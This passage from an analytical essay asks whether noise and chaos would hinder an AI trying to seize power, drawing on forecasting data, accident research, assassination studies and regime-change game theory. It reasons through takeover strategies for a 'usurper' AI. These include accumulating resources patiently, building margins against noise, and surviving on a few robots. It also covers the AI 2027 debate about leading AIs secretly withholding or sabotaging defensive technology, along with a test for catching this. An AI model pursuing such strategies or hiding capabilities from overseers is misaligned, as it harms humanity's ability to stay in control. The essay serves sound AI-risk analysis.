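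The growth model partly supports both Barak and Kosoy. Anyone can follow the rule "back the side that grows faster", as Barak would expect. But Kosoy's argument requires only that the usurper grow faster, which could result entirely from short-term skills such as better engineering. Whether people with short-term AI could match that growth depends much more on technology and access to it than on chaos.

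### Less benefit is not no benefit

Jeffrey Heninger responds on the AI Impacts page that Barak and Edelman conflate the skill needed to perform as well as possible with the benefit of a little more intelligence. Chaos reduces that benefit, but performing well may still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to discover and apply. Heninger also objects to measuring the difficulty of a prediction by its time horizon alone, since astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead but nobody can predict a pinball's path a dozen bounces ahead.

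Heninger therefore thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. Even a small advantage can matter if it recurs. An AI that made the better decision 52% of the time would have about a 90% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent, equally important decisions.

One objection to arguments from chaos is that they "prove too much", since they would also rule out human achievements such as eradicating smallpox. This objection has less force against Barak and Edelman's essay, because they can answer that they claim only diminishing returns and that people succeeded with fairly simple plans. The question then becomes how much predictable structure people have yet to discover. A skeptic would have to argue that little is left for an AI to find, while leaving room for the progress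 people expect to make themselves.

The essay's weather example shows why this is difficult. Forecasts have become much more accurate as technology has improved, though they still get worse quickly the further ahead they go. A meteorologist who assumed that weather could never be predicted further ahead than an early model allowed would have placed the plateau too early.

### Why some complex rules are fragile

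In the exchange with Kosoy, Barak also claimed that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, citing theorems from the analysis of Boolean functions. A Boolean function is a rule that turns a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, treat such rules as voting systems and measure how well their answers survive random errors.

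A rule's noise stability is the average product of its answers before and after noise, counting yes as +1 and no as −1. The original inputs are random, and noise flips each one with probability δ. The stability is 1 if the answer never changes. If the rule gives yes and no equally often, the stability equals the correlation between the two answers, so it is 0 when they are unrelated.

Parity is the most fragile rule. It asks whether the number of yes inputs is odd or even, so every flip reverses the answer. With n inputs its stability is

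ρⁿ, where ρ = 1 − 2δ.

The table compares parity with majority vote and with a rule that uses only one input. Each of the 21 inputs has a 5% chance of flipping, so ρ is 0.9.

| Rule | Correlation with the noiseless answer | How often the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 21 inputs | 0.11 | 55% |
| Majority of all 21 inputs | 0.75 | 88% |
| One input only | 0.90 | 95% |

As the number of inputs grows, parity's correlation falls toward zero. O'Donnell and Tan show that majority vote's correlation instead approaches 1 − (2/π) arccos ρ, which is 0.71 here. A majority vote among a million people is therefore almost as stable as one among 21.

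Parity is fragile because the effect of each input depends on all the others. Any Boolean rule can be written as a weighted sum of parities over different groups of inputs. If W_k is the sum of the squared weights on groups of k inputs, the rule's stability is the sum of ρᵏW_k over all k. Noise therefore only slightly weakens the parts of a rule that depend on one input at a time, but it nearly eliminates the parts that depend on many inputs jointly. For a majority of three, W₁ is 3/4 and W₃ is 1/4, which gives a stability of 0.86.

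This supports Barak's claim for one kind of complexity, but a rule can be bad even if noise rarely changes its result. Suppose the right decision is the one that most of 21 facts favor, and an observer gets each fact wrong 5% of the time. If the observer follows the majority of the observations, the decision is right 88% of the time. It is right only 58% of the time if the observer relies on a single observation, even though noise changes that observation just 5% of the time.

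If the right decision depended on the parity of the 21 facts, even a perfect reasoner with the same observations would be right only 55% of the time. Barak's conclusion is therefore strongest where everything interacts with everything else, and much weaker where many separate influences add up, as in economic growth.

### Does a usurper need an elaborate strategy?

The AI's plan to escape with a single remark is much like parity, since a change at any link changes the outcome. Other plans are more like majority votes. Suppose that 21 officers will decide who controls a capital, and that each independently has a 5% chance of changing sides at the last moment. A plot that needs all 21 loses at least one of them 66% of the time. If the usurper needs only a majority and has 11 supporters, it loses the majority 29% of the time. With 15 supporters, it loses the majority about once in 2,000 times.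 A usurper can protect itself against noise by building a wide margin, without predicting what any particular officer will do.

Professional pinball players do something similar. Heninger describes them catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, which is repetitive but avoids the chaos.

Gathering resources is the most obvious simple strategy for a usurper. Money, computing power and influential friends are useful in almost any circumstances, so the usurper can collect them before knowing what it will need them for. If one of its businesses fails, others may make up the loss. The failure also reveals nothing about the usurper's plans, because honest businesses fail too, so q is close to zero in the retry model.

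Barak and Edelman count this as long-term planning, and say that a takeover might involve setting up many companies, running successful political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories. But some of these tasks can tolerate much more noise than others. A usurper with thirty companies may need only ten to prosper, whereas the discovery of one laboratory could end the attempt. A patient usurper might therefore accumulate resources for years by simple means and depend only at the end on a fragile plan in which every step must succeed.

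A commenter argues that the essay would have to rule out every elaborate strategy, since an AI needs only one that works. But the AI would also have to identify that strategy in advance, and noise makes that hard.

Defenders can use simple strategies too, and they usually start with more resources. At the growth rates above, a usurper with a tenth of its rival's resources would need about 23 years on average to catch up. A weak usurper can't wait that long if the defenders are watching, so it may need a clever plan to make up for what it lacks, and noise is most likely to ruin plans of that kind. Noise of this kind therefore favors whoever has more resources, which at the start is normally the defender.

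One participant in the LessWrong discussion of pinball compared this advantage to a handicap in Go, where even a perfect player loses to an average one who starts with enough extra stones. Another replied that people who aren't worried about AI are giving it stones. If companies put AI in charge of more of their money and machinery, the usurper could gain the larger share of resources without an elaborate strategy.

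### AI forecasters in 2026

There was little direct evidence on how well AI could forecast world events when Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, but there is now a good deal. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

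| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, but Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. But such a small gap between the teams would have looked remarkable a year earlier. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a 95% confidence interval of −28.6 to −11.4 for the spring 2025 score, so the professionals were clearly better then.

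Other comparisons also find that AI has nearly caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. One of them, built by Cassi AI, scored better than the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about events without close precedents. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the test compares improving AIs with a fixed human record. The institute adjusts for this statistically but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams answer the same questions in the same season.

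De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, describes changing position in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, De Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By late August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

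These results could mean that AI has caught up with the best forecasters because both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, as Barak and Edelman would expect, or that AI is about to overtake them. If the bots' score stayed near zero for several more seasons while the underlying models kept improving, that would be good evidence of such a limit. If the bots took a clear lead, that would show that people had missed predictable structure. Either result would mainly apply to questions that resolve within months, not to strategies that take decades.

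A usurper could benefit from AI forecasts even if they were no more accurate than human ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI can answer the same kind of question quickly and cheaply, so a usurper could use it to compare hundreds of plans. However, defenders can buy the same service, and they have less need to hide their intentions when using it.

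Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which are harder than the kind most tests measure. A usurper needs to know what would happen *if* it bribed a minister, not just whether the minister will resign by June. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters on these questions, though they expected gradual improvement.

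Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Ministers who take bribes may belong to governments that were already collapsing, so the forecast could show that governments often fall after a bribe even if bribery doesn't cause the fall. To test for cause and effect, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

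Forecasters are particularly bad at predicting AI progress, and this matters more to defenders than to usurpers, because defenders have to judge what a future usurper could do. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Defenders who rely on such forecasts may prepare for a much weaker usurper than the one they face.

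## Do defenders only have to keep things running?

Defenders who underestimate a usurper may still be safe if staying in power takes little effort. The fourth premise of the argument from noise assumes that it does, but surviving year after year also depends on many things all going right. The defenders' main advantage is that they can often fix one failure before the whole system collapses.

Suppose that two power lines supply a capital, and the city goes dark only if both are down at once. Each line fails λ times a year on average, independently of the other, and a repair takes 1/μ years on average. The average time until the first blackout is then

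(3λ + μ) / (2λ²) years.

The table shows the result if each line fails once a year.

| Average time to repair a line | Average time until the first blackout |
|---|---|
| No repairs | 1.5 years |
| One month | 7.5 years |
| One week | 28 years |
| One day | 184 years |

Without repairs, the second line delays the blackout by only six months. Nearly all of the protection comes from people who notice a broken line and fix it quickly. Noise can reduce that protection by slowing repairs or by making lines fail more often. When repairs take one day, the average time to a blackout is 184 years. Doubling the repair time cuts that to 93 years, and doubling the failure rate instead cuts it to 46.

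### When small faults combine

Repair takes time and an understanding of what has gone wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems allow too little of either. He classified systems by their complexity and how tightly they were coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each process quickly sets off the next, and nobody can pause the sequence or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mix-up over one course can usually wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought such systems would eventually have a serious accident, however careful their operators were.

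Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed. A relief valve on the reactor then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. Its light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it closed, so the operators believed it was shut. They also misread the other instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Each fault was small and familiar, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

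Backups don't fully solve this problem, because they add parts that can interact. Other researchers have objected that Perrow was too pessimistic. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled, yet they go for years with few serious accidents. They do this through constant training and by letting junior staff stop an operation that looks unsafe. This is a good reply to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it doesn't support premise 4 much, because these organizations stay safe through continual effort.

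Noise can therefore bring down a tightly coupled structure even if nobody is attacking it. A usurper would still need to be ready to take over afterwards. Most governments contain both tightly and loosely coupled structures. A passport office can close for a week without much harm, but an electricity grid has to balance supply and demand every second.

### Leaders who lived or died by chance

A government can also depend too heavily on one person. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, tested how much the death of a national leader changes a country's institutions by comparing assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Comparing countries that had assassinations with countries that didn't would have been misleading, because assassins tend to strike in troubled times. War alone more than doubles the chance of an attempt.

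Once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, who survives depends largely on luck. In 1939 Hitler escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall because he left 13 minutes before it exploded. He had to catch a train because bad weather had prevented him from flying back to Berlin. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, and killed several bystanders.

Jones and Olken found 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The assassin used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. The leader's age and time in office did not predict which of these 251 attempts would succeed, and neither did whether the country was a democracy or at war. This supports treating the outcome as chance.

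In autocracies, a move to democracy within about a year was 13 percentage points more likely when an attempt killed the leader than when it failed. The leader's death also raised the share of later leaders who took and left power lawfully, by 19 points. The effect on democracy was still visible after ten years but had weakened considerably after twenty. In democracies, the leader's death changed neither measure.

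This is unusually good evidence that noise can change who rules, because the comparison isolates the effect of something as small as a bullet's path. It is less informative about usurpers, because Jones and Olken excluded attempts by people trying to seize power for themselves, and the assassin doesn't gain power when a country becomes a democracy. Three quarters of attempts also fail, and Jones and Olken estimate, more tentatively, that a failed attempt on an autocrat slightly reduces the chance of democracy. By that estimate, the average attempt raises the chance by only about three percentage points.

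Dictators' deaths in general are less disruptive. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of these cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. The 43% figure is a poor measure of the effect of losing a leader, because the other exits include coups and civil wars, when the regime was already in trouble. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) puts survival at about 80% even in dictatorships built around one person, and says the elite has strong reasons to keep things as they are.

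These results are compatible with those of Jones and Olken. Even with a 13-point increase, most autocracies remain undemocratic after an assassination, and Jones and Olken found a much smaller effect when autocrats died naturally or by accident. A long illness may give insiders time to agree on a successor, which they don't have when a leader is assassinated.

An institution can survive the loss of its leader when a rule determines the successor, other people already know how to do the job, and officials expect one another to follow the rule. It is fragile when one person settles every dispute and controls every appointment. A ministry that relied on a single AI model for all its decisions would have the same weakness, even if it employed thousands of people.

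### Rulers who brought themselves down

Rulers can also lose power through their own errors. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined 270 cases since 1800 in which a country became more democratic, and asked whether the rulers had intended it. Treisman counts a choice as a mistake if another feasible choice would have given the rulers a better expected result. A reasonable decision based on false information can therefore be a mistake, but a good gamble that fails is not.

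On average across eight definitions of democratization, rulers deliberately chose reform in 23% of cases and fell without making a clear mistake in 3%. In the other 74%, at least one mistake probably contributed. That share ranged from 67% to 85% depending on the definition. In half of all cases, the rulers made two or more mistakes. The table lists the most common kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | Share of cases |
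|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% |
| Using violence that strengthened the opposition | 22% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% |
| A major failure of foreign policy, such as losing a war | 17% |

In Guatemala's 1944 election, for example, the government's candidates were credited with about 4,000 more votes than people had cast, and disgusted officers overthrew the dictator. In 1982 Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands, convinced that Britain would not fight, and was forced out after Argentina lost the war.

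Treisman argues that it is surprising how long some autocrats survive. "Day after day", they have to balance repression against concessions, keep the army loyal and detect plots. They also have poor information, since people who fear the government don't give pollsters honest answers. The mistakes that result aren't noise, because the rulers could have avoided them. But such mistakes are more likely in a less predictable society, so noise can hurt defenders by leading them to misjudge their position.

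The 74% doesn't show how dangerous a mistake is, because Treisman studied only cases that ended in democratization. If rulers in general make comparable mistakes in half of all three-year periods, a period with a mistake is nearly three times as likely to end in democratization as one without. If they make them in 74% of all periods, mistakes make no difference. Hindsight may also make the rulers' errors look more avoidable than they were, although a second person who coded 14 of the cases found mistakes in as many of them as Treisman did.

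### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Computer security defenders had to act quickly in October 2026, when two critical flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, counts them among the flaws that AI discovered.

TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how leaked details turned what was supposed to be a routine fix into a scramble, in which some website owners shut their sites down as a precaution. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix came out. Operators then spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version, and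 how to tell whether it had installed. If an operator had a 95% chance of getting each step right, about one site in seven would have remained open to attack.

Kelly (2026) reports in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told operators to install the fix immediately or disconnect. By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet succeeded, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The remark quoted in that title, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, suggests that the defenders succeeded partly because the attack was difficult.

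Some attacks succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers reached password data and login secrets at a European government body, and that there were signs they had used AI agents. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls. But according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, these breaches didn't grow into the mass attacks that many people had feared.

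The web survived partly because it is loosely coupled in Perrow's sense. Breaking into one site doesn't open the others, and an owner can disconnect a site while repairing it. But a disconnected site can't serve its users. Japanese banks went offline, so an attacker who only wanted to close them would have succeeded without breaking in.

The leak was an accident that neither side could control in time, and it hurt the defenders by forcing them to hurry. Neglect also hurt them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem for two years. The emergency fix did not end the work, because researchers revealed another serious flaw within a week, according to *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

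### Who would build the defenders' tools?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that better technology could let defenders hold out even against a very capable AI. His July 2025 essay responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, and the US government trust AIs that secretly have other goals. The AIs eventually kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, quotes passages from Buterin's essay and replies to them in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025).

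Buterin thinks that a bioweapon is unlikely to kill everyone cleanly if people have prepared. Sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings could slow an infection, and wearable devices might treat it. He argues that by the time the strongest AI can turn forests into factories, the second-strongest should be able to install some filters. He wants most defenses to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") instead of hunting attackers, since a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system. Such protection fits premise 4 well because a filter, once installed, works without anyone having to predict the attack.

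In the same discussion, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objects that the best AIs in the scenario are all allied and would supply all of this technology. If a defense threatened their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo agrees and adds that the leading AIs might have used their head start to put rival developers out of business.

Tom Davidson, another participant, replies that sabotage could give the AIs away. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and have human experts draw up a separate list. A good idea that appeared only on the experts' list would suggest that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to. If the AI concealed three good ideas and the experts had a 30% chance of thinking of each, they would find at least one 66% of the time.

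Kokotajlo doubts that this would be enough, because an AI might omit the same idea for innocent reasons. Some employees would conclude that the AI was hostile, but they couldn't persuade the rest. When Lukas Finnveden challenged this, Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and insisted on building defenses. Davidson's test is therefore most useful to people who are already suspicious, and in *AI 2027* the company's leaders are not.

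The participants also disagree about whether a second company could help. Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind the leaders would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month lag matters little when installing equipment across a country takes years. Finnveden points out that if no company's AI is trustworthy, the AIs may cooperate against people and divide the gains.

Kokotajlo accepts that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. Noise would then play a larger role, but he still expects the AIs to win, because they would be more capable and would start from a better position. An AI that the government already trusts has many of a defender's advantages.

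### When the status quo is a handover

Such an AI might not need to attack anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI plotting to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

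*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the handover could happen. In its example, two investment firms use equally good AIs to choose trades. One has a team that studies each recommendation before trading, and the other follows its AI without checking. If the AI reliably trades better than people do, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade far more often. Other organizations face the same pressure to defer to AI, so the most powerful AI is likely to be running much of the economy before anyone knows whether it is dangerous.

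Noise gives the careful firm an advantage that the example omits, because a firm that makes fewer trades has fewer chances of ruin. Suppose one trade in a million is ruinous. A firm that makes 1,000 unchecked trades a day then has a 22% chance of ruin in a year of 250 trading days, while a firm that makes ten a day has a 0.25% chance, even if its checks catch nothing. But nearly half of the reckless firms would still be in business after three years, probably richer than their careful rivals.

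If this account is right, the handover to AI is itself the status quo, so noise that preserves the status quo also preserves the handover. Suppose people make all of a government's decisions today, and each year they pass 10% of those they still make to AI. After 20 years, they make 12% of the decisions. If accidents halt the process in one year out of four, they make 21%. The accidents slow the loss of control but don't reverse it. People who wanted to reverse it would need a plan of their own, which noise could also disrupt.

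MIRI's essay argues that taking back control would do more harm with each passing year, even if a frightening accident persuaded people to try. A hospital that starts using AI and goes from saving 100 patients a week to 200 can't return to the old system without letting 100 more people die each week. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for one minute instead.

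The PHP case partly contradicts this pessimism, because banks and website owners did disconnect important systems at short notice. But each owner could decide alone, knew what the problem was and expected to reconnect soon. Shutting down an AI that ran much of the economy, perhaps permanently, would require many rivals to act together while experts disagreed about the danger.

### An AI that depends on human industry

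Some skeptics of AI takeover argue that disorder would hurt an AI at least as much as it hurt people. AI runs on electricity and chips, and people maintain the power stations and factories that supply them. If a takeover attempt wrecked the economy, the grid might collapse within days, shutting down the data centers. On this view, automating enough industry to manage without people would be harder than killing them, and would take years.

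The usual reply is that an AI could survive on much less than a modern economy. Solar panels can last 30 years, and good chips can last decades. In a simplified version of the argument, a single chip connected to a solar panel controls two robots, which scavenge parts to build more robots and connect more chips. The AI could do this slowly if nobody were left to stop it.

Noise is a serious danger to an AI that starts this small. Suppose that each robot builds 1.5 others on average before it breaks, with builds and breakdowns occurring at random and at constant rates. A population of n robots eventually dies out with probability

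(1/1.5)ⁿ.

The chance is 44% for two robots and 0.03% for twenty. As with Haldane's mutations, accidents are most dangerous while numbers are low. So the skeptics are right about an AI that has to strike before it has its own robots and power, but an AI with a few dozen working robots in different places could probably survive the disorder.

An AI that isn't ready to do without human industry has a strong reason to keep it running, so it would defend the same power stations and supply chains that people do. This dependence gives people time to find out what the AI wants, and limits what copies of it could do outside the big data centers. But a patient AI could wait while companies automate their factories for ordinary commercial reasons. Each power station or chip plant that could run without human staff would make the AI less vulnerable to disorder among people.

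## Which way does noise push when power rests on expectations?

As long as power stations, banks and armies need people to run them, whoever wants to control a country needs most of those people to obey. They often obey because they expect everyone else to. A soldier who refuses an order alone goes to prison, but one who refuses along with the whole army may get a medal from the next government. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do.

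A government can therefore last for years even though most people dislike it, then fall within days once they expect it to fall. Coup plotters exploit this by trying to look as if they have already won. Random events can also change these expectations, and not always in the defenders' favor.

### Thresholds and sudden collapse

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1. Those two bring in the person at 2, and soon all 100 are rioting.

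If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the original case and a lone troublemaker in the new one.

In general, if F(r) is the share of the crowd with thresholds of r or less, and r(t) is the share rioting at step t, then

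r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The riot stops growing when F(r) equals r. Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. At most about six people riot when the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but nearly everyone riots when it is just above that. Secret police could not measure the spread of thresholds precisely enough to tell these two crowds apart.

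Random variation in who turns up tends to prevent riots in the first example, because one missing person can stop a riot from spreading. Suppose each crowd is a random sample of 100 people from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99. About 37% of crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so just over half of crowds have at most one rioter. Random variation in who knows whom has a similar effect. When Granovetter simulated crowds in which friends count for more than strangers, the crowd that would otherwise all have rioted usually had only one rioter.

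Randomness in people's behavior can do the opposite. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act against their thresholds. Someone with a threshold of 10, for example, joins in about 12% of the time when nobody else is rioting, and rioters sometimes go home even though their thresholds are met. The average error rate was only about 3%. When thresholds had a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, a quarter of the crowds rioted almost to the last person without these errors, while practically every crowd did so within 25 steps when errors were included. Across all the simulated crowds, the errors started some riots that would otherwise have failed, but never stopped one that would have succeeded.

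Random behavior gives the riot many chances to get going, because someone who hesitates now may act on impulse a minute later. A missing person, by contrast, leaves the same gap in the crowd all evening. A usurper benefits in much the same way from being able to retry a step.

The effect of errors also depends on the crowd's preferences. With a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, the crowd settles at about one rioter. If 15 people rioted at once, almost everyone else would follow, but once everyone was rioting, about 86 would have to go home together to end it. Errors are therefore much more likely to start a full riot than to end one. With a mean threshold of 75, these numbers would be reversed, and errors would help to restore calm.

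Macy and Evtushenko suggest that such accidental beginnings may explain surprises like the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but they tested the idea only in simulations.

### Why the regime falls below 1 − c

Granovetter's rioters can see how many others have joined, but people deciding whether to defy a government often have to choose before they see what others do. They have to guess how strong the government is and what everyone else will guess. Economists study this with global games, coordination games in which each person has slightly different information.

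The regime falls if the share of people attacking it exceeds its strength, θ. An attacker gains 1 − c if the regime falls and loses c if it survives, where c is between 0 and 1. Someone who stays at home gets nothing either way, so attacking makes sense only if the chance of the regime falling is more than c.

Suppose first that everyone knows θ exactly and that it lies between 0 and 1. The regime falls if everyone attacks and survives if nobody does, and either way each person was right to do what the others did. The theory can't predict which will happen.

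Small private errors remove this ambiguity. Each person's only information about θ is x = θ + ε, where ε is that person's own random error. People attack if their x is below some cutoff x\*, and the regime falls if its strength θ is below some level θ\*. Two conditions determine θ\*.

At strength θ\*, the attack is only just large enough. The people who attack are those with errors below x\* − θ\*, so

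P(ε < x\* − θ\*) = θ\*.

Someone who sees exactly x\* is undecided, which means that they put the chance of the regime falling at c. From that person's point of view, the regime falls if their own error is more than x\* − θ\*, so

P(ε > x\* − θ\*) = c.

The two probabilities add up to 1. Therefore θ\* + c = 1, and

θ\* = 1 − c.

The size of the errors doesn't affect which regimes fall. If attacking costs 0.4, every regime with a strength below 0.6 falls, whether people's information is excellent or terrible. This is because the undecided person, however well informed, cannot tell whether most others saw a higher or a lower value, and so considers every size of attack, from nobody to everybody, equally likely.

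The errors do affect how many people attack. When they are spread evenly between −σ and σ, the cutoff is (1 + 2σ)(1 − c) − σ (Lukyanov 2025, *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*). The table shows the share of people attacking when c is 0.4.

| Regime's strength | Errors up to 0.01 | Errors up to 0.1 | Errors up to 0.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 70% | Falls |
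| 0.58 | 100% | 70% | 62% | Falls |
| 0.62 | 0% | 50% | 58% | Survives |
| 0.70 | 0% | 10% | 50% | Survives |

When people are well informed, a slight decline in the regime's strength, from 0.62 to 0.58, is enough to make everyone attack when no one would have before, so the regime looks secure until shortly before it falls. When people are badly informed, a regime may survive even when half of them attack it.

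Environmental noise can also change the regime's strength, for example through a failed harvest. Suppose such shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 and people see the new strength accurately. A regime whose usual strength is 0.7 then has a 16% chance of falling below the 0.6 it needs to survive, while one at 0.5 has a 16% chance of rising above 0.6 and surviving. A regime that has lasted a long time is probably already above 0.6, so it has more to lose than to gain from such shocks.

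The model assumes that only attackers receive the reward, but much of the benefit of a better government goes to everyone, including people who stayed at home. Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, shows that nobody attacks unless taking part in a successful revolt brings an extra benefit that outweighs the drawbacks of attacking. That benefit might be a job under the new government or just not having to feel ashamed.

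The result also depends on people having little information in common. If they share a precise enough view of θ, both outcomes become possible again. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, give the condition for a single outcome when beliefs follow bell curves:

β ≥ α²/(2π).

Here α and β are the precisions (1 divided by the variance) of shared and private information. If shared information gives the regime's strength with a standard deviation of 0.1, private information must have a standard deviation of about 0.025 or less. Otherwise, a rumor could decide whether the regime falls without changing the regime's strength.

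### When poor information protects a regime

The size of people's errors did not affect the result because the payoffs were fixed. Iachan and Nenov (2014), in *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games*, let the payoffs vary with the regime's strength. They find that poorer private information makes a regime less stable if its strength affects payoffs more when it falls than when it survives, and more stable if the opposite is true.

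Currency attacks are an example of the first case. A government promises to keep its currency at a fixed exchange rate, and speculators sell borrowed currency in the hope of buying it back for less. If the government abandons the rate, speculators gain more the weaker the economy is. If it keeps the rate, they lose only the fixed cost of the trade. Speculators with poor information have to allow for both a very weak economy and a very strong one. The chance of a very weak economy raises their expected gain, but the chance of a very strong one doesn't add to their loss, so more of them attack.

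In a bank run, by contrast, poor information makes waiting more attractive. This is because depositors who withdraw from a bank that survives miss out on future returns, and they miss more if the bank is strong. If the bank fails, the advantage of having withdrawn in time doesn't depend on its underlying strength.

An example shows the size of the effect. In the first case, an attacker gains 1 − θ if the regime falls and loses 0.5 if it survives. In the second, the attacker gains 0.5 if the regime falls and loses θ if it survives. The table shows the strength below which the regime falls, again with evenly spread errors.

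| Largest error | Gain depends on strength (currency attack) | Loss depends on strength (bank run) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

A government could resemble either. If a strong government punishes failed rebels much more harshly than a weak one does, rebels are like the bank's depositors, and confusion about the government's strength helps protect it. But if rebels mainly hope to seize what they can from a collapsing state, and expect to get more the weaker it is, confusion encourages them to attack. Noise in what people know can therefore help either side, even when everyone is trying to judge the same fact.

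The effect also depends on the regime's reputation. Iachan and Nenov find that when people start with a weak shared belief about θ, giving more weight to their private information makes the regime less stable if they initially believed it was strong, and more stable if they believed it was weak. A government with a reputation for strength therefore benefits when people have little other information.

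### What people learn when an attack fails

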